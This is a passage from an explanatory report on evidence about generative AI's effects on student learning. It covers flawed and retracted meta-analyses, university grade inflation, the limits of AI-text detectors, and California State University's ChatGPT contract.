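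This is useful evidence against a large early effect on American scores. But summer falls in searches are an indirect measure of students' AI use, and errors in such a measure tend to push an estimated effect towards zero. Most of the analysis also stops in 2024, and use has grown considerably since then. Even in the Chinese county, the estimated loss in the average exam score was only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and a loss of that size would be difficult to see in noisy data for whole cities and states.

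The OECD will publish more results from PISA 2025 next year, on foreign languages in April and on learning with digital tools in May. The next full round should come in 2029, because PISA has moved to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive. By then the OECD will have data on AI use from two rounds and can check whether scores fell most in countries where use rose most. Other differences between countries could still affect that comparison.

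Testing the same students twice would provide much better evidence. Countries that already hold national tests at two ages could link each pupil's results and, with consent, add records of AI use from the apps. The records would need to distinguish requests for finished essays from requests for explanations, and show when each pupil started using AI. Researchers could then see whether pupils who began having AI do their work fell behind others who had been making the same progress. They might not find many pupils who never use AI, so they would have to compare different amounts and kinds of use.

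## Reviews of the research: a retracted meta-analysis and what strict screening leaves

Until countries link pupils' results over time, the quickest way to a general answer is to combine existing studies, usually in a meta-analysis, which averages their effects. Several meta-analyses have reported that AI raises students' results by 0.7 to 1.2 SD, roughly three to five times the gains in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean tutoring trials. In April 2026 a journal retracted the best known of these meta-analyses. Reviewers at Stanford University kept only studies with strong causal designs, about one paper in thirty, and found mixed effects.

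### How a meta-analysis reaches its average

A meta-analyst collects the studies that meet a set of criteria, converts each result into SDs and takes a weighted average. In the most common version, each study's weight is:

weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

SE is the study's standard error. It measures how far chance could move the study's result, and it shrinks as the number of students grows. τ² (tau squared) measures how much the true effect varies between studies. If every study estimates the same effect, τ² is zero, and a trial with 1,000 students counts 20 times as much as one with 50. If the studies disagree widely, τ² is much larger than SE², and the two trials count almost equally. Studies of AI in education disagree widely, so small ones strongly influence the average.

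Small studies are also the most exposed to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave null results unpublished. Suppose that an AI tool raises scores by 0.2 SD, and that many researchers test it on 25 students with AI and 25 without. The standard error is about 0.28 SD, so a gain is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.55 SD. Roughly one trial in ten would exceed that threshold by chance, and the average gain in those trials would be about 0.7 SD. If journals published only those trials, a meta-analysis would overstate the true effect more than threefold. With 1,000 students in each trial, most trials would reach significance and their average gain would be close to the true effect.

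Findings of harm can be inflated in the same way. In Barcaui's surprise test of 85 students in Brazil, only a gap of more than about 0.43 SD could be statistically significant, so the measured loss of 0.68 SD may be an overestimate.

### The retraction of Wang and Fan's review

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.87 SD, and higher-order thinking and students' perceptions of their learning by about 0.46 SD each. They recommended using ChatGPT broadly across grade levels. Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), and Riley says it was viewed 400,000 times before the retraction.

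Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Once they corrected for publication bias, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, listed errors in copying data from the studies, inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. Two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had not resolved these issues, and the critics urged the editors to consider retracting the paper.

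The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. *LLAMA LIMA*, a meta-analysis of mathematics studies (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), quotes the retraction note, according to which "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined the editor's confidence in the paper's validity and conclusions. *LLAMA LIMA* adds that the reanalysis received only a fraction of the attention the original did.

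The editor's judgment that the analysis was unreliable does not mean that ChatGPT doesn't help. But even with the discrepancies corrected, the analysis would not have supported its conclusion, because most of the underlying studies could not isolate ChatGPT's effect.

### What the underlying studies compared

*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in Wang and Fan's review and in an earlier review by Deng and colleagues, which had reported a gain of 0.70 SD from 62 studies. The two reviews shared 31 studies, so their similar results do not independently confirm each other. Wang and Fan's 51 papers included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a paper without a control group and another meta-analysis.

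Lawson and colleagues excluded those four, along with two studies in which students never used ChatGPT themselves. They then checked whether the groups in each of the remaining 46 comparisons had similar teaching methods, equal practice on the kind of task tested, and equal time to learn.

| Finding | Comparisons, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Groups clearly alike in all three respects | 3 |
| Groups clearly different in at least one | 17 |
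| Too little information to tell | 26 |
| No direct measure of learning | 10 |
| ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT in the test | 8 |

In 16 of the 17 comparisons where the groups clearly differed in what they received, the ChatGPT group had an advantage, such as feedback or help with problems that the other group did not get. Only 28 of the 46 comparisons measured learning directly without ChatGPT at hand. The ChatGPT group did better in 18 of these, but the groups were clearly alike in only two of the 18.

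The 26 unclear comparisons may have been fair but poorly described. Unequal groups are not always a mistake, since a school may want to judge a whole package, as in the Nigerian trial. But a study of a whole package cannot show that ChatGPT was the useful part.

The measured effect of AI depends heavily on whether students can use it in the test. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of students learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Overall, AI raised exam results by 0.14 SD, which is not statistically significant. The effect was −0.06 SD (margin of error −0.36 to 0.24) in the studies that barred AI from the exam and 0.76 SD in the three that allowed it. Nothing else that Maier and colleagues checked, including course length and the students' level, explained the differences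 between studies. Three studies are not many, but the pattern is what Lawson and colleagues would expect if AI improved aided performance, a gain that a meta-analyst could easily record as learning.

### An average gain of 1.19 SD

*Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, a preprint by Tang, Wang and colleagues covering 52 studies, reports an even larger gain of 1.19 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 88th percentile. By comparison, the pupils in Sierra Leone gained 0.258 SD from about 15 hours with Gemini. If an ordinary school year adds 0.15 to 0.21 SD, as the Nigerian results imply for that setting, 1.19 SD is worth roughly six to eight years of schooling, yet 44 of the 52 studies lasted eight weeks or less.

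The individual results vary widely. Even after removing two extreme results, Tang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could lie between −2.27 and 4.64 SD. An effect at the upper end would put an average student ahead of all but about two in a million. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about a quarter of them would be negative. Because the estimated variance between studies is so large (τ² = 2.98), a study of 50 students gets about 98% as much weight as a study of 1,000.

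Of the 52 studies, 42 had 100 participants or fewer. The average gain was largest, at 1.52 SD, in studies with 51 to 100 participants. It was 0.35 SD in the six studies with 101 to 150 participants and 0.67 SD in the four with more than 150. These differences could be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues also ran Egger's test and found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as publication bias would cause. The test also estimates the effect that a study would find if it were so large that chance played no part. This estimate was −0.34 SD, with a margin of error from −1.09 to 0.41. The range includes zero, so the estimate doesn't show that AI does harm, but the whole range is far below the average of 1.19. Small studies may have larger effects for other reasons, for example because a researcher can supervise 60 students more closely than 600. In the body of the paper, Tang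 and colleagues advise caution about the average, but the abstract gives the 1.19 without mentioning publication bias.

The review also shows signs of carelessness. The average gain was 1.33 SD in science and technology subjects and 1.31 SD in all others, but the overall average was 1.19. Since every study belongs to one group or the other, it is hard to see how the overall average could be lower than both. One study marked as included, of a nursing chatbot, appeared in a journal's first issue of 2022, although the review was meant to cover papers published after ChatGPT's release.

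### Smaller averages

The broadest attempt to correct for publication bias is *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pools 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. The corrected average is 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected one, with an uncertainty range from zero to 0.323. The effect in a new study could fall between −1.5 and 1.9 SD, and no kind of use produced consistent benefits.

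The correction may be too strong. Replicability-Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that RoBMA, a method Bartoš helped develop, pulls real effects towards zero because it averages over several statistical models, including some that assume no effect. A corrected estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that AI does nothing. However, 0.196 SD is close to the gains in the better trials, such as 0.21 SD a week later at Middlebury and 0.23 SD in English in Nigeria, which is some reason to think the correction is not far off.

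The best counterexample is the review by Strohmaier and colleagues. Its sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies of mathematics with 6,061 participants and finds an average gain of 0.52 SD, with no sign of publication bias. The team is also more careful than most. Two researchers code every study. If a study's data look implausible or its references do not exist, the team writes to the people who ran it and excludes the study if nobody replies.

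Even so, 17 of the 37 studies were not randomised, and the 12 that assigned individual students at random averaged a gain of 0.35 SD. The inclusion criteria did not require that students be tested without AI. The gain also depended on the teacher's role. It was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, 0.21 SD when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher, though only four studies tested that. These figures fit the supervised trials, in which AI did best as part of a lesson that adults had planned.

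Other meta-analyses may have worse flaws. Strohmaier and colleagues cite O'Neill (2026), who audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious quality problems in all of them.

### What Stanford's reviewers kept

The reviewers at Stanford's SCALE initiative maintain a repository of papers on AI that are relevant to schools. They pick out those with strong causal evidence and summarise what each group of studies found, without calculating an average. An AI model first sorts the papers using standards adapted from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government programme that assesses education research. Researchers then read the papers the model has prioritised.

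| | March 2026 review | November 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers considered | 818 | 868 new ones |
| Papers with strong causal evidence | 20 | 32 more, 52 in total |
| Of these, on students' use of AI | 14 | 28 more |
| Student studies in American schools | 0 | 5 |

The first result, 20 papers out of more than 800, partly reflects what the papers were about, although critics often quote it as a sign of poor research. Fesler and colleagues classed 46% of the 818 as descriptive and another 46% as technical, for example tests of how well a model marks short answers. Only 8% were randomised trials. The November figures are a fairer guide to quality. Of the 868 new papers, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment. The AI model passed 97 of these to human readers, who kept 32. About one in six of the papers designed to measure an effect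 therefore met the standard.

The screening could also have excluded good studies, since no researcher checked the 104 trials and quasi-experiments that the model screened out. The repository consists mainly of preprints, so it can miss papers that appear only in journals or come from other institutions. It seems to have missed the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, which is not among the countries Fesler and colleagues list for their 14 student studies, though the trial may instead have failed the screening. Relying on preprints also means that most of the evidence has not been peer reviewed, but the alternative was a long wait for journal publication.

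The screening removes studies with unfair comparisons but not those that are too small. At least six of the 32 new studies had fewer than 60 participants. One had 24, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 SD or larger. Walker and colleagues still cite that study as evidence about outsourcing.

### Outsourcing, learning support and lasting gains

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, and that neither use improves learning consistently. The evidence on outsourcing is more limited than this suggests. Four of the new papers support the conclusion: Barcaui's experiment, the ALEKS study, the analysis of Middlebury's seven outsourcers, and the 24-person study, in which beginners had ChatGPT write complete programs and then understood little of them. The Turkish experiment from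 the earlier review also supports it, but none of these studies has both a large sample and students randomly assigned to outsource.

For learning support, Walker and colleagues cite nine papers with immediate gains and four with no benefit over ordinary materials or practice software. The nine include the Taiwanese trial of personalised problems, in which every group used AI. In another, set in a large online course in Turkey, personalised AI messages improved midterm results but not final exam scores.

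The update also weakens one of the March review's main conclusions. In March, Fesler and colleagues wrote that tools with teaching safeguards, such as step-by-step guidance in place of answers, showed more promise than general-purpose chatbots. By November the evidence was mixed. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In German schools, a chatbot with prompts about learning strategies did no better than a plain one. The 20 studies in the March review were too few to settle the question, and the 52 in the update may be too.

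Walker and colleagues overstate the findings of the MIT brain-recording study. They cite it as evidence that American undergraduates who used AI did worse on assessments taken without AI, but the study did not test what participants knew.

Their most important finding is still that no study shows gains lasting longer than about a week. Strohmaier and colleagues add little on this point because only three of their 37 studies included a delayed test.

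### Standards for better studies

Many of these problems have simple remedies. Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure learning after students lose access to AI, and to check whether the effects last and carry over to other tasks. Lawson and colleagues ask for a full description of what both groups did, equal time and practice, and tests that measure learning directly. They accept unequal groups when the aim is to judge a whole package, provided that researchers attribute any effect to the package rather than to ChatGPT. Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues call for preregistered experiments, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data.

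Preregistration makes it harder to hide null results, because the registered plan is public even if no paper follows. It also lets readers see when researchers change the analysis. In the Turkish chatbot experiment, for example, the registered analysis gave a smaller loss than the published headline figure.

Researchers also need to record who used AI and how. Maier and colleagues note that the programming studies often did not control whether students used the tool they had been given. None of the 37 mathematics studies measured how familiar students already were with AI.

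The most detailed guidance on evaluation is the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, released in April 2026 after the centre brought together 30 experts in computer science, economics and other fields. It is meant for projects in poorer countries, including tutoring tools, and has four levels. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* lists them as questions, which the trials in earlier sections help to illustrate:

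| Level | Question | Example from education |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI give the desired responses? | GPT Base answered only 51% of the Turkish practice problems correctly |
| Product | Does it lead to meaningful interactions? | Tennessee pupils messaged Khanmigo in 17% of sessions in which they made a mistake |
| User | Does it support users' thoughts, feelings and actions? | Students with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as the control group |
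| Impact | Does access improve people's lives? | They scored lower on the exam |

Companies can measure the first three levels cheaply from their own records, and may be tempted to stop there. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, warns that data on engagement and technical performance cannot show whether a tool improves learning.

Critics often object that trials are too slow. The Turkish students used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and the journal article appeared in 2025, when better models were already available. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes one full trial to set a baseline, then quick comparisons between versions of the product, using substitute measures where needed. Developers would run another full trial once the tool, its users or their circumstances had changed enough.

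This works only if the substitute measure predicts learning. In Tennessee, the three-in-a-row rule improved results during practice but not on the test a week later, so practice results were a poor substitute there. A short unaided test a week after the lesson is safer, and the Tennessee study used one after a single class period of practice. Measuring how much knowledge students lose over a school year still takes the full year.

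Strohmaier and colleagues update their review every two months, publish each version and remove studies when problems come to light. Between the fifth and sixth versions they added five studies and dropped two, and the average gain fell from 0.57 to 0.52 SD. Journals have no established way to make such corrections to a published meta-analysis, so errors such as Wang and Fan's can remain uncorrected for a year.

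Results may also go out of date more slowly than the models. Strohmaier and colleagues found no clear link between how recent the AI was and how much students learned. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* reports no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. Many of the underlying studies are weak, but if better models do not change the effect much, a careful trial of last year's chatbot is still useful evidence about this year's.

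## University grades as a measure of learning

Universities have no common test like PISA, so grades are the main record of what their students have learned. A grade usually combines supervised exams with coursework that students do on their own. If students use AI to do their coursework, their marks for it can rise while their knowledge falls, and the final grade may hide the loss. Grades were already a weak measure of learning before ChatGPT, as records from Harvard and the University of California San Diego show.

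### How a final grade can rise while students learn less

Suppose coursework counts for 60% of a course grade and a supervised exam for 40%. Students start outsourcing their coursework. Their average coursework mark rises by 15 points and their average exam mark falls by 15, so their average course grade rises by 3 points.

| | Weight | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 60% | 70 | 85 |
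| Supervised exam | 40% | 65 | 50 |
| Final grade | | 68 | 71 |

The final grade rises by 3 points because:

change in final grade = 0.6 × change in coursework mark + 0.4 × change in exam mark

With these weights, the overall grade falls only if the exam loss is more than 1.5 times the coursework gain, so a 15-point coursework gain could offset an exam loss of up to 22 points. In the Chinese county, where homework marks rose by 18% and exam marks fell by 20%, the same weights would have produced a slight rise in the overall grade.

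The grade also misranks students. A student who did all the work alone would get 68, while a classmate who outsourced it would get 71. If the exam counted for 60% instead, the average grade would fall by only 3 points. A small change in grades is therefore weak evidence that learning has changed little.

### Grades before and after ChatGPT

Three studies use difference-in-differences to test whether grades rose more in courses where AI can do more of the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analyses 507,076 grades in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, from 2018 to 2025. It measures each course's exposure to AI as the share of tasks in its autumn 2022 syllabus that were writing or coding. The university had published these syllabuses before ChatGPT came out.

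The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course with only writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. In the average course, 24% of tasks were of these kinds, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points. To test whether students had learned more or outsourced their work to AI, Chirikov split the courses by how much homework counted towards the grade. Exposure to AI made no clear difference to the share of As where homework counted for less than the median of 30%, but the effect was 16 points larger where it counted for more. Better learning should have raised grades in both groups, so outsourcing is the likelier explanation. Chirikov had no separate exam marks, so he cannot say whether students learned less.

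*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) compares courses at an Israeli university in which take-home work and presentations made up at least 40% of the grade with courses in which they made up at most 10%. Grades rose about 1 to 1.5 points more (out of 100) in the first group, and the chance of failing fell by 30%. When the researchers matched each course with a similar one, the gain shrank to between 0.5 and 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant in the second year. They found no clear rise in courses where instructors standardised the grades. Grading to a fixed distribution hides changes in learning as well as the effects of outsourcing work to AI.

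Hausman and colleagues also looked for harm in later courses. Students who had taken introductory take-home courses after ChatGPT's release scored 0.9 points higher in later take-home courses than earlier students had, and 0.5 points lower in later courses with in-class exams. The researchers interpret this as a loss of basic skills, but the 0.5-point difference is well within the range of chance.

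*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, found the smallest effect. It analysed about 1.2 million course grades from a public university in the American Midwest between 2016 and 2025, and measured how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work in 2019. After ChatGPT's release, grades in courses based entirely on such work rose by between 0.01 and 0.07 points, on a four-point scale, relative to courses with none. The estimate is 0.01 if the pandemic's effect on grades had ended by 2023, and 0.07 if it had fully persisted. An effect above 0.11 points is unlikely under either assumption. The Texas estimate on the same scale, 0.12 points, is not much larger.

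Zumel Dumlao and colleagues argue that effects this small do not yet amount to an erosion of grades. They also checked whether grades still rank students as before. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted a grade 0.21 points higher within a course, and this link did not weaken more in courses with much unsupervised work than in others. This is reassuring about ranking, but admissions tests measure what students knew before they arrived, so the check does not measure how much they learned afterwards. The study's syllabus archive also lacks some of the largest programmes, including computer science and business, where students may use AI most.

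None of these results rules out the pattern in the invented course, where final grades rose by only 3 points out of 100. At the Midwestern university, unsupervised work still makes up 50% to 63% of the grade in the typical student's course.

### Coursework against supervised exams

A more direct test is to compare the same students' work with and without supervision. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compares homework and exam marks over two semesters at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework marks gave some indication of exam marks in business calculus, but little in more advanced courses. Handwritten homework was no more reliable than online homework, since students can copy out a chatbot's solution by hand. The classes were small and the study had no data from before ChatGPT, so the link may always have been weak in the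 advanced courses.

*Argus* (2026) has that earlier baseline. It describes a system that scores homework for signs of AI use and applies it to coursework from 2020 onwards. In spring 2020, students with higher scores did slightly better on exams (a correlation of 0.16). The correlation was close to zero in 2022 and 2023. By spring 2026 it was about −0.52 on both midterms and −0.31 on the final, so students whose homework looked most like AI output tended to do worst. Selection could explain this, if weaker students were more likely to use AI, but instructors can still infer much less from polished homework about what a student knows than they used to.

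In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano gave his economics class at Brown University a closed-book, take-home midterm under an honour system, and the class averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced that the final would be supervised, and 27 of the 86 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final, according to an analysis of the published marks in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026).

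Even if a harder exam or more anxiety lowered everyone's marks, students who did well on the midterm should still have tended to do well on the final. Topaz and Bahl estimate that the correlation should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. They cite earlier research on 18 courses whose exams moved online in the pandemic, which found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised marks. The Brown midterm therefore measured almost nothing that the final measured. Either outsourcing or a final on substantially different material would explain this. The marks alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right or which students cheated.

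### Grades that were unreliable before AI

UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) concerns school grades, which the university relies on to choose its students. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of first-year students whose mathematics placement results fell below high-school level grew nearly thirtyfold, to about one in eight. About one in twelve were below middle-school level. (The first version of the report gave one in eight for this group too, and the university corrected it.)

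School grades did little to predict which students would need remedial mathematics. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the lowest remedial course had a perfect 4.0 average in school mathematics. Across the intake, the correlation between school mathematics grades and placement was only about 0.25, so grades accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in placement. The university admits mainly students with high grades, and this narrow range weakens the correlation, so grades may be more informative among all school leavers.

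The working group attributes the fall in mathematics to the pandemic, the University of California's decision to drop admissions tests, grade inflation in schools and increased admissions from under-resourced schools. It does not blame AI for this fall, and mentions AI only once, among possible influences on reading and writing. AI cannot have started the rise in the number of students placed in the lowest mathematics course, because that number had already grown from fewer than 100 a year when the course began to nearly 400 in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

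San Diego noticed the problem because it gives new students a mathematics placement test. Its evidence on writing is much weaker. The share of students needing extra writing courses was about 19% in both 2018 and 2024, but the university changed its placement method in between, and most students now take the new version unsupervised. More than 1,400 University of California professors have since asked for admissions tests to return, according to *UC weighs reinstating SAT, ACT requirements over math skill shortfalls* (2026).

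Claybaugh (2025), Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, reported in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that As made up 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. She attributed the rise mainly to pressures on instructors, such as competition for students. Most of the growth came before ChatGPT; the share jumped during remote teaching and changed little afterwards.

In autumn 2025, after the report but before any new rule, the share of As fell to 53.4%, according to Fox News. That drop of almost 7 percentage points in one term is about half the size of the AI effect in Texas, and the most likely cause is that instructors marked more strictly. Grades can therefore change substantially for reasons unrelated to learning.

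In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit As in each course to 20% of students plus four, as Harvard's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* recounts. A class of 10 can have 6 As and a class of 100 can have 24. The limit takes effect in autumn 2027, and the university will reassess it after three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*. For honours and prizes, Harvard will also replace the grade average with an average percentile rank. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) defines a student's rank in a course as:

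percentile rank = (r − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of students and r is the student's position counted from the bottom. A student who comes third in a class of 21 has r = 19 and a rank of 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9.

These changes will help employers and prize committees tell students apart, but they will not make grades a better measure of how learning changes over time. If a whole class learned less than the previous year's, the instructor could still award the same number of As. The ranking also has the same weakness as the grades behind it, because the student who outsourced the coursework in the invented course would still rank higher. Claybaugh's separate advice that instructors consider seated exams does address that weakness.

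### Why AI detectors cannot repair the record

Software for detecting AI-written text often makes mistakes, which is a problem for universities that want to keep take-home work. Topaz and Bahl review the main tests of these detectors. A 2023 test found that 14 detectors were all less than 80% accurate. They missed about a fifth of AI-written passages, and about half once someone had edited or paraphrased them. In another 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers but hardly any by American schoolchildren.

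Newer AI-text detectors are better. A 2026 test of four tools on 160 documents found few false alarms, and one tool did well even on AI text disguised to look human. But only 40 of the documents were entirely human-written, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The researchers advise against using such tools as the only evidence in serious cases.

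If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation. Lowering the false positive rate usually makes the detector miss more AI text.

Even a perfect detector could show only that AI wrote a passage, not what mark the student would have earned alone or whether a student who used AI for explanations had learned from them. Detectors are more useful for studying whole classes, as in *Argus*, where false alarms matter less because nobody is punished.

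### What other assessments can detect

| Method | Main cost | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised written exam | Rooms, invigilators and marking | What each student can do without AI | Skill at long essays and projects; trends, if the paper changes |
| Oral exam | Examiners' time for every student | Whether a student understands the work they handed in | Small changes across a whole year group |
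| Same questions reused each year | Keeping the questions secret | Whether students now know more or less than earlier ones | Topics outside those questions; the cause of any change |
| External standardised test | Fees, test development and students' time | Differences in grading standards between institutions | Most of what a particular course teaches |

Supervised exams are the obvious first step, and some universities are already returning to them. Princeton cut its scheduled take-home finals from 168 to 49 between spring 2025 and spring 2026, according to Topaz and Bahl. However, marks usually fall when supervision begins, even without AI. In a study they cite of two online courses, average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam supervision, partly because it deterred cheating and perhaps partly because students found it stressful. If marks drop when a university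 introduces supervised exams now, the drop is therefore not a measure of AI's harm.

Oral exams are good at exposing outsourced work because students have to explain it on the spot. In a course of 300 students, twenty-minute exams take 100 hours of examiner time, or 200 with a second examiner to check the marking. Examiners also vary their questions, which makes one year's results hard to compare with the next year's.

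Reusing questions takes little effort and is the best of the four methods for tracking learning within a course, but in small courses it can detect only large changes. With 300 students a year, a comparison of two years would reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 SD or more, larger than the losses in the Turkish chatbot experiment (0.19 SD) or the ALEKS placement tests (about 0.16 SD). Detecting a loss of 0.16 SD would take about 600 students a year, so most departments would have to pool several courses or years.

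External tests are most useful at admission, when they let a university compare applicants from schools with different standards. According to UC San Diego, the SAT and ACT mathematics sections cover only material that the University of California requires applicants to have studied. No comparable test exists for most degree subjects, and developing one would take a long time.

Universities could record exam and coursework marks separately, which would have revealed the 15-point loss in the invented course. Lecturers who still have an unpublished exam paper from 2019, with its marks, could reuse some of its questions under the same conditions. Both steps would cost almost nothing.

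## Contracts, funding and the incentive to play down harm

A university that reused old exam questions might find that its students now know less than earlier ones did. Some critics doubt that universities want to find out. They argue that universities hold the marks that would show harm, but benefit from good results through enrolment, rankings and state funding tied to graduation, and have AI purchases to justify. They add that the lecturers and researchers who would find harm depend on universities for jobs and data, and conclude that harm is under-reported.

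An institution can under-report harm by hiding a result, describing it softly or never measuring it. Antidepressant trials provide examples of the first two. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the American drug regulator's records of 74 trials with the journal publications. The regulator had judged 36 of the trials negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only 3 were published as failures. Turner's team could identify the unpublished trials because the regulator had a full list. Nobody has such a list of universities' AI evaluations, and even a full list would not include studies that were never run.

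There is no documented case of a school, university or AI company suppressing a finding that AI harmed learning. The closest allegation is about economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that staff had left OpenAI's economic research team amid concern that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible economic harm. There is better evidence of describing possible harm to learning mildly or not measuring it, most of it in universities' own documents about their AI contracts.

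### How well each step holds

Universities hold their students' marks, but they don't hold all the evidence. PISA doesn't depend on university marks, and the Chinese county's education bureau gave researchers marks that reflected badly on its schools. AI companies hold students' conversations with the chatbots, and privacy terms prevent those from being matched to the marks.

Universities have an incentive to report good results. In 2022, Columbia University admitted that it had sent inaccurate figures to the *U.S. News* ranking. But employees do not always keep quiet. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, had exposed the problem by checking the figures against other data.

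Funding tied to graduation could hide harm even if nobody is dishonest. In the Israeli study of grades, fewer students failed courses with a lot of take-home work after ChatGPT's release. A university with a graduation target would record that as progress. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* presents AI as a way to raise graduation rates and shorten degrees, so the university could meet its targets while its students learned less. According to LAist, California's Legislative Analyst's Office said a lack of detailed financial reports made it difficult to tell which parts of the university's ten-year graduation drive were most cost-effective.

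Universities sometimes publish bad news anyway. UC San Diego reported its students' weak mathematics, and Harvard its own grade inflation. In both cases the authors wanted a change of policy, and San Diego could attribute much of the problem to schools and the pandemic. It is harder for a university to publish evidence that AI harms learning when its leaders have just defended an AI contract in public.

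Professors' dependence on their university probably limits their access to data more than it limits their criticism. Professors at both universities discussed below have openly attacked the AI contracts, but they cannot compare students' AI use with students' marks without the university's permission.

### California State University

California State University (CSU) has about 470,000 students on 22 campuses. In February 2025, it announced that it would give all of them and its staff ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot sold to universities. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that the 18-month contract cost $17 million and that CSU awarded it without competitive bidding. In an internal planning document from December 2024, CSU's leaders called a possible partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told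 NPR that the document showed how thoughtfully the system had chosen a vendor, and that OpenAI was the most cost-effective option.

Evans and Clark (2025) told the university's trustees in *The CSU Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the aims were equal access, better teaching, preparation for work and more efficient administration. They said the chatbot was helping people to "accelerate learning", but proposed no test of whether it did. As evidence of progress, they reported that users had activated more than 93,000 accounts by June 2025, over twice the number expected, and that 2,880 faculty members had completed one of the training courses.

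That August, Clark told state legislators that the strategy was already producing results, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Higher Education* (2025). His colleague Leslie Kennedy then described the licence's privacy terms and a grant scheme for teaching projects, and said that more than 4,300 faculty members had taken training.

The grant scheme is the closest CSU came to research on learning. It gave $3 million to 63 faculty projects, an average of about $48,000 each. Evans and Clark expected most projects to study the best uses of AI and to share their findings among the faculty. Such research can help lecturers, but it does not measure the average effect of giving everyone a chatbot. The plan did not mention publishing the findings outside CSU.

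CSU also surveyed its students and staff in autumn 2025 and received more than 94,000 responses, from roughly 18% of those invited. About 64% of students said AI had affected their learning positively and 35% said negatively. The Turkish and Middlebury experiments found that students' impressions are poor evidence of learning. The responses are also weak evidence about the contract, because only about a quarter of the 84% of students who used ChatGPT used the version CSU had paid for, according to NPR.

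The survey has also been described in soft terms. Clark cited it as showing strong support for AI because majorities reported a positive effect on their learning and work. In the same survey, about 65% of students and 59% of faculty doubted that AI was benefiting education overall. CSU's FAQ describes AI as "already widely used and valued across its community" and does not mention these doubts. CSU did not hide them, however. San Diego State University put a dashboard of the results online, and the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* takes its figures from there.

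In May 2026, CSU renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year. It faced $144 million in budget cuts at the time, and faculty had petitioned for cancellation in January, according to EdSource (2026). The FAQ lists the reasons for choosing OpenAI again:

- data privacy
- continuity for people already using the tool
- price
- more users
- room to explore further uses

None of these is a learning result. CSU says it pays $1.60 per user, compared with $8 a month from the next cheapest provider. The $1.60 must also be monthly, since $13 million divided by 675,000 users and 12 months is about $1.60.

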